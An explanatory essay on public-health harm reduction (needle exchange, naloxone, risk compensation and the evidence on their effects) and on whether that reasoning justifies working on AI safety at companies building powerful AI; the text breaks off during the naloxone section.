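# Public-health harm reduction as a model for AI risk mitigation

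## What harm reduction is and how it came to be applied to AI

Harm reduction is a public health approach that reduces the damage an activity does without requiring people to stop doing it. Its best-known forms concern drugs. Syringe services programmes, also called needle exchanges, give sterile equipment to people who inject drugs so that they do not catch HIV or hepatitis from one another's needles. Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses that could otherwise be fatal. People can get either without giving up drugs. LaBelle and Holtgrave, in *Harm Reduction and Its Role in Improving Health Outcomes*, also count seat belts, airbags and bicycle helmets as harm reduction tools.

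Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety now defend their work in the same way. They expect companies to build very powerful AI systems whatever anyone else thinks, and they would rather help make those systems safer than stand aside. How good this defence is depends on how the original argument works.

### Origins in the AIDS epidemic

The older approach to drugs is use reduction, which means lowering how many people use them, or how often. Abstinence and prohibition are its strict forms. The United States government explicitly adopted use reduction in its first National Drug Control Strategy, in 1989. The strategy made reducing overall drug use the highest priority and set numerical targets, usually cuts of 10% in two years and 50% in ten. In *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, Caulkins and Reuter (1997) thought the goal in the accompanying slogan, a "Drug Free America",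 was about as feasible as an America free of schizophrenia.

Drug users did much to create the alternative. Marlatt (1996), in *Harm Reduction*, traces it to the Netherlands, where users of hard drugs in Rotterdam founded a kind of trade union, the Junkiebond, in 1980. Their input led to Amsterdam's first needle exchange in 1984. The city's health service delivered syringes in bulk once a week, and the union handed them out and collected the used ones. Then HIV began to spread through shared needles, and the number of syringes exchanged rose from 100,000 in 1985 to 720,000 in 1988. In Britain, a group of physicians called the Rolleston Committee had already recommended in the 1920s that doctors prescribe narcotics to some addicts. Doctors around Liverpool still did so when the city hosted the first international conference on harm reduction in 1990.

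In the United States, drug users and their allies organised the first harm reduction services in the 1980s. Private foundations paid for many of them because, from 1988, the federal government restricted the use of its money to buy syringes. LaBelle and Holtgrave note that the phrase "harm reduction" did not appear in the National Drug Control Strategy until 2022.

The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, gave a more exact definition in *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of its 2001 report on tobacco, *Clearing the Smoke*. It defined a harm-reduction policy as one that assumes the undesired behaviour may continue and aims to lower the total damage, including the damage from continuing. The institute cautioned that this definition describes an aim, and that theory usually cannot settle in advance whether a given measure achieves it. A policy of pure abstinence might turn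 out to reduce total harm more than any other.

Use and harm can even move in opposite directions, so a government that tracks only the number of users may wrongly conclude that things are going well. Caulkins and Reuter give the example of cocaine in the United States, where household surveys recorded a sharp fall in the number of users while emergency rooms recorded a sharp rise in cocaine cases. In 1991, fewer than 4% of people who had used cocaine in the past year said they had sought emergency help for drug use, so the small group in serious trouble could grow while the much larger group of casual users shrank.

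### Total harm and the break-even point

Reuter and Caulkins (1995), in *Redefining the goals of national drug policy*, put the relation between the two goals into a formula:

total harm = amount of use × harm per use

Harm per use is the average damage done by one act or one user. Under the formula, a use-reduction programme can backfire by making the remaining use so much more dangerous that total harm rises. Later writers split the first term in two. In *Principles of Harm Reduction*, the Institute of Medicine credits MacCoun and Reuter (2001) with a version that multiplies harmfulness per use by intensity per user and by the prevalence of use. *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime* (MacCoun and Martin, 2008) keeps those three factors and sums the result across types of harm. The two-factor version is enough to work out when a safety measure increases total harm.

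Write U for the amount of use and h for harm per use, so that total harm starts at U × h. A measure cuts harm per use by a fraction r, which leaves h × (1 − r). Suppose that people respond by multiplying their use by k. Total harm is now k × U × h × (1 − r), and it equals the original total when k × (1 − r) = 1, that is, when

k = 1 / (1 − r)

| Cut in harm per use (r) | Use multiplies by (k) at break-even | Rise in use that cancels the gain |
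|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 11% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 900% |

If a measure halves the harm per use, use has to double to cancel the benefit. Growth in use can easily offset a weak measure, but it is very hard for it to offset a strong one. If a programme makes injecting 10% safer, a rise in injecting of about 11% cancels the benefit, whereas injecting would have to grow tenfold if the programme made it 90% safer.

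The calculation assumes that extra use does as much harm on average as existing use, which is often false. MacCoun and Martin point out that most drug users consume little and that the heaviest users suffer and cause a disproportionate share of the harm. If a safety measure halves the harm per use and attracts mainly light users, use can more than double before total harm returns to its old level. If the measure encourages the heaviest users to take more, total harm reaches that level sooner. The formula also treats harm as one quantity, but Caulkins and Reuter doubt that anyone can add it up, since no common unit covers both battered children and burglaries.

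### Risk compensation

Use may rise after a safety measure because people who had stayed away start, people who would have quit carry on, people who had quit relapse, or existing users do more. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made the activity less dangerous. (Papers on naloxone often use the term "moral hazard" for this.) The offset is the share of the safety gain that risk compensation cancels, which can be partial, full or more than full. In the notation above, it is (k − 1)(1 − r) / r. If a measure halves harm per use and use then rises by 50%, total harm falls by 25% instead of 50%, and the offset is one half.

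The idea owes its prominence to a 1975 study of car safety by Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago. Peltzman examined the first American safety rules for cars, from 1966, which required manufacturers to fit seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20% higher without the rules. In a 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman recalled that he had asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without them, and that the assistant had found no benefit. Peltzman concluded that drivers who felt protected drove more recklessly, which offset virtually all of the expected reduction in deaths. The rules appeared to have saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents.

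Later work has not supported an offset of that size. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but the engineering effect of the devices was far larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model on richer data and found little or none. In 2001 the Institute of Medicine wrote in *Principles of Harm Reduction* that a substantial literature had refuted the original result, and that people do speed more but fewer of them die. It cites Chirinko and Harper (1993), who found that airbags cut fatalities by 13.8% to 26.1%, while deaths of pedestrians and cyclists rose. Peltzman's suspicion about whom compensation harms has therefore held up better than his estimate of its size.

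How people respond to a safety measure also seems to depend on the kind of measure. The same chapter quotes the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, who held that drivers show no measurable response to safety features they cannot see, or to features that only make a crash less severe. (The airbag result fits the second claim badly.) According to Evans, drivers do respond when a safety change also improves performance. With better brakes, for example, they drive faster and follow more closely. A company that builds AI knows exactly which safety methods it has installed, and some of those methods make its product work better, so some response would not be surprising. Researchers have built formal models of how large it might be.

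Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it, shows what partial compensation looks like in medicine. Most studies in which men who have sex with men knew they were taking the real drug found some increase in sex without condoms. *Meta-analysis finds rise in overall STI incidence following PrEP initiation*, from the European AIDS Treatment Group, describes a 2024 review led by Nikolaos Georgiadis and Dimitrios Papamichail, in which chlamydia and gonorrhoea became more common after men started PrEP but syphilis did not. Part of that rise may reflect a general increase in these infections already under way in many countries. PrEP still lowered the men's risk of HIV, and the added harm came from other, mostly curable diseases. A change in behaviour therefore doesn't by itself show that a safety measure has failed. The change has to be large enough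 to pass the break-even point, where the added risk cancels the benefit.

### The argument carried over to AI

The most direct use of the analogy is *AI Security is Harm Reduction*, a short post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worried about AI publish. The post tries to explain why its author, who disapproves of AI, works on AI security. This choice puzzles the author's friends and relatives, and sometimes the author as well.

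One account of harm reduction begins in Philadelphia in the early 1990s, at Kensington and Allegheny, a street corner with a decades-old drug trade, where people were contracting AIDS from shared needles. The local chapter of ACT UP, the AIDS activist group, began distributing clean needles. The law treated needles as drug paraphernalia, and Prevention Point, the organisation that grew out of this effort, soon faced the Drug Enforcement Administration and many arrests. A legal battle won the city an exemption that reportedly still stands. In this account, the episode shows the two sides of the harm-reduction debate. Supporters said that the harm was going to happen anyway, so it might as well be smaller. Opponents said that the activists were implicitly condoning drug use.

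The author then applies the supporters' reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which go on to design better ones. The author thinks companies will pursue it "whether or not I approve", and does not condone it, but holds that if it is going to happen it might as well be secure.

The author's proposed equivalent of the clean needle is formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. The author suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI may rewrite itself into something closer to ordinary program code, because running an algorithm directly is faster than simulating it inside a neural network. Proofs about that code could then help prevent the system from escaping and make its workings readable. They could also ensure that parts of the system have chosen properties, which could help with inner alignment,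 the problem of getting a system to pursue the aim its developers trained it towards. They would not solve outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right aim.

The argument is thin in places. The post offers no evidence for its prediction that recursive self-improvement is inevitable, and the technical part depends on a guess about how future systems will rebuild themselves. Its most important omission is whether companies would pursue recursive self-improvement sooner, or on a larger scale, once someone had made it look secure. In the formula, "use" would be the amount of such development (how many companies do it, how fast and at what scale), and harm per use would be the expected damage from each system, which is the probability of damage multiplied by its size. Peltzman's question about cars also applies to the product of use and harm per use here.

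Refusing to condone an activity answers only one of the objections to harm reduction. MacCoun and Martin distinguish people who judge drug policy by its consequences from those who think drug use wrong in itself. To tell them apart, they imagine a drug called "Rhapsodol", which gives half an hour of pleasant visions and has no after-effects. Someone who would still ban it probably objects to the use itself. The Philadelphia volunteers can fairly reply to such a person that handing over a needle does not express approval of injecting. But the complaint that harm reduction "sends the wrong message", which MacCoun examined in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), can also be a prediction that more people will take up the activity, and the volunteers' private disapproval does not answer that. An AI company may likewise cite good security work as a reason to go ahead with a project,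 whatever the people who did the work think of it.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, made a fuller version of the argument without the public-health label in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. Karnofsky recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and helping an AI company that is more careful than its rivals, which is the hardest of the four. Karnofsky concedes that a world in which many people help AI companies seems worse than one in which hardly anyone does, but considers the second world out of reach because most of the people pushing AI forward do not believe in, or do not care about, a risk to humanity's survival. Worried people who stay out would therefore not slow things much. Karnofsky also claims that a careful company need not speed up the race if it releases nothing more advanced than its competitors have. In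 harm-reduction terms, this is a claim about the amount of use, and a company under commercial pressure could easily break the condition. Karnofsky says that helping a careful company has the highest downside of the interventions on the list, and discloses being married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies in question.

Both writers use "anyway" narrowly, to mean that AI development would continue without them. That is probably true of nearly every individual, but development might not continue if many such people refused or if governments intervened. Illegal drug use has persisted through decades of government efforts to stop it, which is much stronger evidence of inevitability than anyone can yet offer for AI. The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, are also few and easier to find than drug users.

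Others have used the analogy to argue for much less. In a 2023 article for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, a body for people who manage financial risk, Gonzalez and Gonzalez recommend harm reduction as a middle way between shutting AI down and letting it grow unchecked, neither of which they think realistic. They want to reduce biased or unfair decisions, hacking, misuse and loss of privacy through public information, consultation with affected groups and rules that avoid criminal penalties. Few people would quarrel with any of this, partly because it depends so little on the comparison with drugs. Gonzalez and Gonzalez do not disapprove of banks using AI, so they have no moral puzzle to resolve, and a bank that finds its credit model treating applicants unfairly can withdraw the model. Their proposal is ordinary risk management under a new name. The details of the original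 argument matter for the LessWrong author, who needs the analogy to justify taking part in something the author thinks should not happen.

### Five conditions

For that argument to justify a measure, five conditions have to hold.

1. **The activity will go on anyway.** This sets the baseline for the whole calculation. If a government could end the activity at an acceptable cost, the fair comparison would be with no use at all, and a safer version could look poor beside it.

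2. **The measure lowers harm per use.** A sterile needle plainly does this for HIV. A safety method for AI has to work on the systems that would do the damage, which may differ greatly from those on which researchers tested it.

3. **Use does not rise enough to cancel the gain.** The limit is the factor 1/(1 − r), so the answer depends on how effective the measure is as well as on how people respond to it.

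4. **The remaining harm falls mainly on those who choose the activity.** The formula does not need this condition, since it adds up everyone's harm alike. The condition comes from the moral side of the argument: people may accept a leftover risk for themselves more readily than they may impose it on others. Even drug policy meets it only roughly. MacCoun, Reuter and Schelling listed nearly 50 kinds of drug-related harm in 1996, and, as MacCoun and Martin report, could not confidently assign a single one to users alone, although the vast majority of individual acts of drug use hurt nobody else.

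5. **Mistakes can be seen and corrected.** Economists could check Peltzman's result because American roads kill tens of thousands of people a year, 41,200 of them in 1998, and a safety rule that failed would show in the count. Some harms take much longer to appear. For tobacco products the Institute of Medicine advised, in *Principles of Harm Reduction*, that regulators should treat wrongly accepting a product as safer as a worse error than wrongly rejecting one.

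## Needle exchange

Needle exchange began as a response to hepatitis. The Amsterdam programme followed an outbreak of hepatitis B in 1983, and HIV became the main reason for it only later. *Effectiveness of sterile needle and syringe programming in reducing HIV/AIDS* (2004), a review by Alex Wodak and Annie Cooney for the World Health Organization, also describes a failed attempt in Edinburgh, where a pharmacist decided to supply sterile equipment after an epidemic of hepatitis B and C, but the authorities soon overruled the decision. By 2004 official programmes operated in more than 40 countries. The LessWrong post on AI security takes the clean needle as its model, so its argument depends partly on how well needle exchange has worked and how it has affected drug use.

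### How a sterile needle prevents infection

HIV and hepatitis C spread through blood. After someone injects, a little blood stays in the needle and syringe, and the next person to use them injects it along with the drug. People share syringes by borrowing, lending, buying or renting used ones, or by picking up discarded ones, according to *Provision of sterile injecting equipment to reduce HIV transmission*, a policy brief from the United Nations drugs office (UNODC). Someone who has a sterile syringe for every injection avoids all of these.

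An exchange may also protect people who never visit it. *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission* (Platt, Minozzi and colleagues, 2017) explains that when more clean syringes are in circulation, each contaminated one stays in use for less time and fewer injections are unsafe. Almost half of all people who inject drugs have hepatitis C, so a borrowed syringe is quite likely to carry the virus.

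Hepatitis C is harder to stop than HIV, partly because it is more infectious. People can also catch it from the containers in which they prepare the drug, from filters and rinse water, and from backloading, which means transferring part of a dose from one syringe into the barrel of another. A new needle does little good if its owner dips it into someone else's container. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham 2022) cites models by Harold Pollack in which needle exchange may control HIV but not hepatitis C.

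Let R be the number of people whom each infected person would infect if there were no exchange. The epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other, so the programme has to cut transmission by more than

1 − 1/R

For example, if R is 1.5, the epidemic starts to die out once transmission falls by more than a third, but if R is 4, transmission has to fall by more than three quarters. A programme that halves transmission would therefore end the first epidemic but only slow the second.

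### Reviews of HIV and hepatitis C

Reviewers have had almost no randomised trials to draw on. Where exchanges are legal, researchers cannot ethically refuse sterile needles to a control group, and where exchanges are illegal, they can hardly assign people to use one. WHO therefore relied on criteria that the biostatistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed for deciding whether an association is likely to be causal. These include how strong the association is, whether other studies repeat it, whether the cause comes before the effect and whether a larger dose has a larger effect. WHO also applied five practical tests, such as cost-effectiveness and the absence of harmful side effects. Wodak and Cooney found "compelling evidence" that more sterile equipment substantially reduces HIV infection, but they also concluded that exchanges alone are not enough to control HIV among people who inject drugs.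 Applying such criteria takes judgement and does not give an estimate of the effect's size.

In *Are needle and syringe programmes associated with a reduction in HIV transmission* (2013), Aspinall and colleagues pooled studies of needle exchange because a then-recent review of reviews had found only tentative evidence that it reduces HIV. The European Union's drugs agency, the EMCDDA, reports their result in *Needle and syringe programmes (NSP) to reduce HIV transmission* and rates the programmes "beneficial".

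The main review for hepatitis C is by Platt and colleagues, published in 2017 by the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They found 28 studies, with 1,817 new infections over about 8,800 person-years of follow-up. Besides needle exchange, they examined opioid substitution therapy, in which people take an oral medicine that reduces how often they inject. They defined high coverage as regular attendance at an exchange or a new syringe for every injection.

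The table gives the results of both analyses as ratios. A ratio of 0.5 means half the risk, and an interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no effect.

| Programme | Infection | Ratio (95% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle exchange, all studies | HIV | 0.66 (0.43–1.01) | EMCDDA |
| Needle exchange, six better studies | HIV | 0.42 (0.22–0.81) | EMCDDA |
| High-coverage exchange, all regions | Hepatitis C | 0.79 (0.39–1.61) | Platt and colleagues |
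| High-coverage exchange, Europe | Hepatitis C | 0.24 (0.09–0.62) | Platt and colleagues |
| Opioid substitution therapy | Hepatitis C | 0.50 (0.40–0.63) | Platt and colleagues |
| High-coverage exchange with substitution therapy | Hepatitis C | 0.26 (0.07–0.89) | Platt and colleagues |

The HIV result is fairly persuasive, mainly because the better studies show a larger effect. The hepatitis C result for exchange alone is weak because it comes from only five studies with inconsistent results. Platt and colleagues judged 17 of the review's 28 studies to be at serious risk of bias and seven at critical risk.

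Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measured coverage. According to *Global review quantifies impacts of progress in reducing hepatitis C risks*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, the European studies tended to ask whether people had a sterile syringe for every injection, while the North American ones often counted visits to an exchange. The number of visits is a poor guide to whether someone ever shares syringes, since a person who goes every week may inject ten times a day. Sterile syringes are what is supposed to protect people, so the European figure is probably the better guide to what full coverage can do, though most programmes may not reach it.

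People often repeat figures for hepatitis C without their qualifications. A report on programmes in Kentucky, North Carolina and West Virginia credited syringe services with a 74% cut in risk, and the journal explained in an *Erratum* (2018) that the figure holds only when the services are combined with medication for addiction. More recently, *Health, Costs, and Injection-Related Infections at a Hypothetical Overdose Prevention Center* cites a 50% reduction in hepatitis C for syringe programmes. Platt and colleagues found an effect of that size for substitution therapy, but could not confirm any effect for exchange alone.

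### The Montreal and Vancouver cohorts

In the 1990s, two Canadian cohort studies seemed to show that needle exchange increased the spread of HIV. Researchers in Montreal and Vancouver recruited people who injected drugs and tested them for HIV over several years. In 1997, Julie Bruneau and colleagues reported that people who used the Montreal exchange caught HIV more often than people who did not, even after the researchers adjusted for recorded risk factors. The same year, Steffanie Strathdee and colleagues reported that frequent visitors to the Vancouver exchange were more likely to have HIV. American opponents of needle exchange cited both studies.

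Comparing exchange users with other people who inject drugs is only fair if both groups would have faced the same risk without the exchange. People who can afford syringes from a pharmacy and inject only occasionally have little reason to visit an exchange, so exchanges tend to attract people who are poorer and inject more. WHO similarly says that where exchanges are illegal, their visitors differ substantially from other users in their circumstances and in how often they inject and share syringes.

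A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 20% of high-risk users and 5% of low-risk users would catch HIV in a year without an exchange. An exchange opens, only high-risk users go to it, and it halves their risk to 10%. A researcher who compares visitors with the other users will find that visitors catch HIV twice as often, although the exchange prevented half of their infections.

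Selection probably explains the excess infections among frequent visitors in Vancouver. Martin Schechter and colleagues re-examined the cohort in 1999 and found that frequent visitors were younger, more often lived in unstable housing, injected cocaine more often and were more likely to sell sex. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, frequent visitors had about as many infections as expected. Selection explains less of the Montreal result, where the excess remained after adjustment, although researchers can only adjust for differences they have measured. Bruneau did not turn against the programmes and later co-authored the Cochrane review.

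Vancouver had a serious HIV outbreak while its needle exchange was open. A cocaine user may inject many times a day, and an exchange that supplies a few syringes per visit cannot cover that many injections. The Vancouver cohort is therefore quite good evidence for Wodak and Cooney's view that exchanges are not enough by themselves, and poor evidence that exchanges spread HIV.

### Whether exchanges increase drug use

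Evidence that needle exchange prevents infections does not show whether it also leads more people to inject. WHO found no convincing evidence of major unintended harm. Wodak and Maher (2010), in *The effectiveness of harm reduction in preventing HIV among injecting drug users*, found no convincing evidence that needle exchange increases injecting. An evidence table from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, includes a study in which people injected significantly less often but their reported sharing hardly changed.

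The usual claim that needle exchange does not increase drug use is weaker than it sounds, because it rests mostly on studies of existing users. Packham points out that the studies behind the older reviews had small samples, relied on self-reported drug use, and seldom considered people who dropped out or effects on people outside the programme. Researchers who follow an exchange's clients can see whether those clients inject more, but not whether clients who left the study went on to inject more than those who stayed, or whether other people in town started injecting because it had become safer. To measure these effects, a researcher needs data on whole populations.

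### Packham's county study

Packham collected data on needle exchanges, overdose deaths and HIV diagnoses in American counties from 2008 to 2016. No official list of exchanges exists, so she took a 2017 directory and traced when each programme opened by researching its history online and contacting its staff. She identified 86 openings in 79 counties between 2009 and 2016 and compared those counties with 1,491 that had no exchange. The overdose figures came from death certificates, and the HIV diagnoses came from federal and state health agencies.

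Her method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. Suppose that the overdose death rate rises from 10 to 16 per 100,000 in counties that open an exchange, and from 8 to 11 in counties that do not. The rates rise by 6 and by 3, so the estimated effect of the exchange is the difference, 3 more deaths per 100,000. The two groups may start from different levels, which is useful here because the counties that opened exchanges had more HIV and more overdoses to begin with. The method is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel paths had no exchange opened. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel beforehand.

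In the version with the most controls, Packham estimates

rate = county effect + year effect + controls + θ × (exchange open) + state-by-year effect + error

where θ is the effect of opening an exchange. The county effect absorbs lasting differences between counties, and the year effect absorbs national trends. The controls include poverty, unemployment and the ethnic make-up of the county. The state-by-year effect removes anything that changed across a whole state in a given year, such as a new naloxone law.

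The estimates below are from her tables. Each percentage is the change divided by the average rate, and the last column shows whether the estimate is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Change per 100,000 | Average rate | Change in % | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV diagnoses | −0.958 | 6.24 | −15.4 | Yes |
| All drug deaths | +1.946 | 16.68 | +11.7 | Yes |
| Opioid deaths | +2.116 | 9.78 | +21.6 | Yes |
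| Opioid deaths, rural counties | +2.513 | 9.99 | +25.2 | No |
| Opioid deaths, urban counties | +1.400 | 9.46 | +14.8 | No |
| Opioid deaths, openings in 2009–2012 | −1.130 | 8.40 | −13.5 | No |
| Opioid deaths, openings in 2013–2016 | +4.156 | 11.37 | +36.6 | Yes |

HIV diagnoses fell by 15.4% in this version and by up to 18.2% in versions that also remove earlier trends. *Are Syringe Exchange Programs Helpful or Harmful?* (Packham, 2019), an earlier draft, also reported both the fall in HIV and the rise in opioid deaths. The 21.6% rise in opioid deaths is the safest figure to quote because Packham converts it into several different numbers of deaths per county. For example, "about 3" a year fits the average county in the sample, which has about 150,000 people, but the counties that opened exchanges had about 553,000 on average.

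If these estimates are right, about two more people died of opioids for every HIV diagnosis that an exchange prevented. HIV is serious but usually treatable, so the added deaths would have more than offset the benefit. This could happen because a sterile needle prevents infection but doesn't make the drug any weaker. Suppose that infection accounts for 80% of the harm of injecting and an exchange halves it. Harm per use then falls by 40%, and injecting would have to rise by 67% to cancel the gain. If fentanyl, a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin, causes so many deaths that infection accounts for only 10% of the harm, the same exchange cuts harm per use by 5%, and a rise of just over 5% cancels the gain. An exchange that was clearly worthwhile in 1990 could therefore, in principle, do net harm in 2015 even if it operated in the same way.

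Packham suggests several ways in which exchanges might increase use. Free supplies make injecting cheaper. Clients meet other users, who can lead them to new and stronger drugs. An exchange may also signal that the police will be lenient. She had no direct data on drug use, so she looked for indirect signs:

- Emergency visits for opioids rose by about 4% in states that opened exchanges.
- Arrests for opioid possession rose by 12.7% to 28.0%.
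- At an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only about 1% of clients accepted a referral to treatment.
- In urban areas, opening an exchange did not increase admissions to treatment.

None of these findings shows directly that people injected more. Packham notes that emergency visits might rise because exchanges teach people to recognise an overdose and call for help, which would save lives. More arrests could reflect police attention. The referral figure suggests that the Portsmouth exchange did little to get people off drugs, but not that it led them to use more.

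### How far to trust the result

The study's HIV finding agrees with earlier research, but the data are poor. Federal agencies withhold small counts to protect privacy, which removes about 75% of the county-year observations. Packham obtained full figures from 34 states and entered zero for the remaining gaps. She reports that the results are not sensitive to this choice.

She finds a rise in overdose deaths in all 105 versions of the analysis she charts, and it is significant at the 5% level in 76 of them. The size of the rise varies more than she suggests. She writes that every alternative comparison group gives a rise in opioid deaths of 14% to 23%, but her table contains two smaller estimates, neither of them significant. The rise is about 9% when she compares new exchange counties with counties that already had an exchange, and about 10% when she uses only the 34 states with full HIV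 data. It increases to about 52% when she includes the counties she had dropped because they recorded no drug deaths in at least one year.

The most serious doubt is about where exchanges opened. Fentanyl reached different parts of the United States at different times from about 2013, and health officials who saw overdoses rising had a good reason to open an exchange. Deaths would then have risen after the opening whether or not the exchange had any effect. Packham shows that death rates in the two groups of counties moved together before the openings, but this check is less reassuring than usual because a sudden shock like fentanyl would not appear in the earlier trend. The state-by-year effects account for a shock that hits a whole state, but not one that hits a single city. When she compares exchange counties only with their neighbours, which probably shared much of their drug supply,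 the rise shrinks to about 15% and is significant only at the 10% level.

The difference between early and late openings fits both explanations. Exchanges that opened before 2013 show no rise in deaths. Packham interprets this to mean that exchanges encourage more injecting, or stronger drugs, and that this became deadly once fentanyl was available. Her critics can reply that only the later exchanges opened during a fentanyl wave. The difference between rural and urban counties does not settle the question, because the margins of error are wide enough that it could be due to chance.

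McKenna, who reviewed the paper for the R Street Institute, an American policy research organisation, makes the siting argument and adds several others. One is that Packham could easily have missed programmes that opened and then closed before 2017. If the exchanges that closed were in places with little need, the ones left in the data would be in places with severe problems. This probably matters less than siting, since Packham found only two closures, though closures were hard to find in her sources. McKenna also points out that many exchanges operate unofficially before their official opening. If so, the opening date marks only a small change in the supply of needles, and a jump in deaths at that date must have some other cause. Deaths rose in the very year of opening, which supports this argument because an exchange would have had little time to change anyone's habits.

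McKenna's argument from older research is weaker. She cites studies in which people who use an exchange are four to five times as likely as other drug users to enter and maintain recovery. These studies may have the same problem as the Canadian cohorts, but biased in the opposite direction, because people who already want to stop may be more likely to seek out a service that offers help.

The journalist Zachary Siegel (2022), in *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?*, objected that the finding contradicts 30 years of data. But Packham noted that little of that data could have revealed a county-wide effect on overdoses. Nobody seems to have published an independent re-analysis of her county data. One that used the date when fentanyl reached each county would be especially useful.

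The programmes have also changed since Packham's data end in 2016. In the surveys she cites, a little over half of exchanges provided naloxone. *State and Local Syringe Distribution Laws* reports that by 2021 more than 90% provided it along with overdose education, and more than 80% gave out fentanyl test strips. Her estimate may therefore be wrong for present-day exchanges even if it was right for those she studied. On the evidence so far, needle exchange clearly reduces HIV, but its effect on overdose deaths is uncertain, and the claim that it does not increase drug use is less certain than defenders of the programmes usually suggest.

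### The federal funding cuts

Scott County, Indiana, which had 23,744 inhabitants and where needle exchange was then illegal, recorded 181 new HIV infections in 2015. After the outbreak, according to *Harm reduction in the USA*, Indiana and neighbouring states legalised exchange, and Congress eased a funding restriction dating from 1988 by letting programmes spend federal money on staff, though still not on needles. The outbreak is good evidence for the first of the five conditions, since banning exchange had not stopped people in the county from injecting and had only led them to share needles.

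In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets". Athol Daily News (2025) reports that it directed the health secretary to ensure that federal grants for preventing and treating addiction do not fund harm reduction efforts that "only facilitate" illegal drug use. Federal money already could not buy needles, so the order mainly affected other supplies. At a health department in Clark County, Indiana, the Sentinel Colorado found boxes of sterile water and cookers, the small containers in which people dissolve drugs, under signs telling staff not to use them. Sharing cookers can spread hepatitis C.

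The order did not make exchanges illegal. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, explains that they mostly operate under exceptions to state laws against drug paraphernalia, which the order left in place. But the order did put pressure on organisations that depend on federal money. Marijuana Moment notes that it also suggests cutting off funding to housing providers that knowingly distribute drug paraphernalia. Idaho has gone further than the federal government, repealing its authorisation for exchanges in 2024, and West Virginia has considered doing the same, according to the R Street Institute's *Why States Should Think Twice Before Banning SSPs*.

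In a June 2026 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Kirk Fetters and colleagues at the University of Colorado estimated what the cuts might do. They built a microsimulation, a computer model that follows many imaginary individuals, to represent the 3.7 million people who inject drugs in the United States over five years. Nobody knows exactly how much of the exchanges' money is federal, so they tried a low figure of 11% and a high one of 80%. In the worst case, in which federal money disappears for all five years, the model projects 39,600 additional deaths, including 15,600 from overdoses, according to the university's own account (Pieters, 2026, *New Study Projects Thousands of Preventable Deaths*).

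Psychiatric News Alert's *Federal Funding Cuts to Syringe Service Programs May Result in 40,000 Deaths* (2026) gives two figures for extra overdose deaths, 16,000 in its opening and 5,600 further down. The larger number must be right, because the same article puts overdose deaths without any cuts at 226,900, and 15,600, which rounds to 16,000, is 6.9% of that, the maximum increase the university reports. In the mildest case, where federal money makes up 11% of budgets and returns after a year, the model gives 1,100 extra deaths, 500 of them overdoses. The worst case has 36 times as many extra deaths as the mildest, mostly because of what the researchers assumed about funding.

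The simulation by Fetters and colleagues cannot show that Packham was wrong, because it assumes that exchanges prevent deaths and by how much. It also leaves out HIV and hepatitis C, although the case for needle exchange is strongest for HIV, so the real toll could be higher than projected. The cuts may provide a better test of Packham's finding than any model. Local officials chose when to open the exchanges she studied, often perhaps because overdoses were rising, whereas the federal order reached every county in the same month. Researchers could compare the change in deaths in counties whose exchanges relied heavily on federal money with the change in counties whose exchanges did not.

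## Naloxone

Unlike a sterile needle, naloxone reverses an overdose. Opioids such as heroin and fentanyl relieve pain and produce euphoria by attaching to certain receptors, but a large dose can also slow breathing until it stops. Naloxone blocks those receptors, so the person starts to breathe again. It has little effect on anyone who has not taken opioids.

Chemists synthesised naloxone in 1960, and for decades only medical staff used it. Dowd's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Economics of Increasing Public Naloxone Availability* (Lancaster University, 2024), dates naloxone's spread to the public from 1996, when the Chicago Recovery Alliance began to hand it out and teach laypeople to use it. Between 2001 and 2018 every American state passed at least one law to widen access. Since 2023 Americans have been able to buy Narcan, a naloxone nasal spray, without a prescription.

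### Why naloxone is a hard test of risk compensation

An infected needle may take years to cause harm, but an overdose can kill the same day. If any safety measure leads drug users to take more risks, one that makes sudden death less likely ought to. If naloxone prevented one in five of the deaths that injecting would otherwise cause, injecting would have to rise by 25% to bring deaths back to their previous level.

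But naloxone reverses the opioid so abruptly that a dependent user wakes up in withdrawal, with nausea, vomiting and pain all over the body. Kerensky and Walley (2017), in *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits*, think this is one likely reason why studies of heroin users have found no clear risk compensation. Most users would do a great deal to avoid withdrawal, so they have a reason not to take a bigger dose just because there is naloxone in the room.

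A kit also protects its owner less than it seems to, because somebody else has to use it. An airbag inflates by itself, but a person who overdoses alone with naloxone in a pocket will probably die. Leonard Evans's rule is that drivers do not change their behavior in response to features that only make a crash less severe. Applied to naloxone, the rule would predict little change in behavior.

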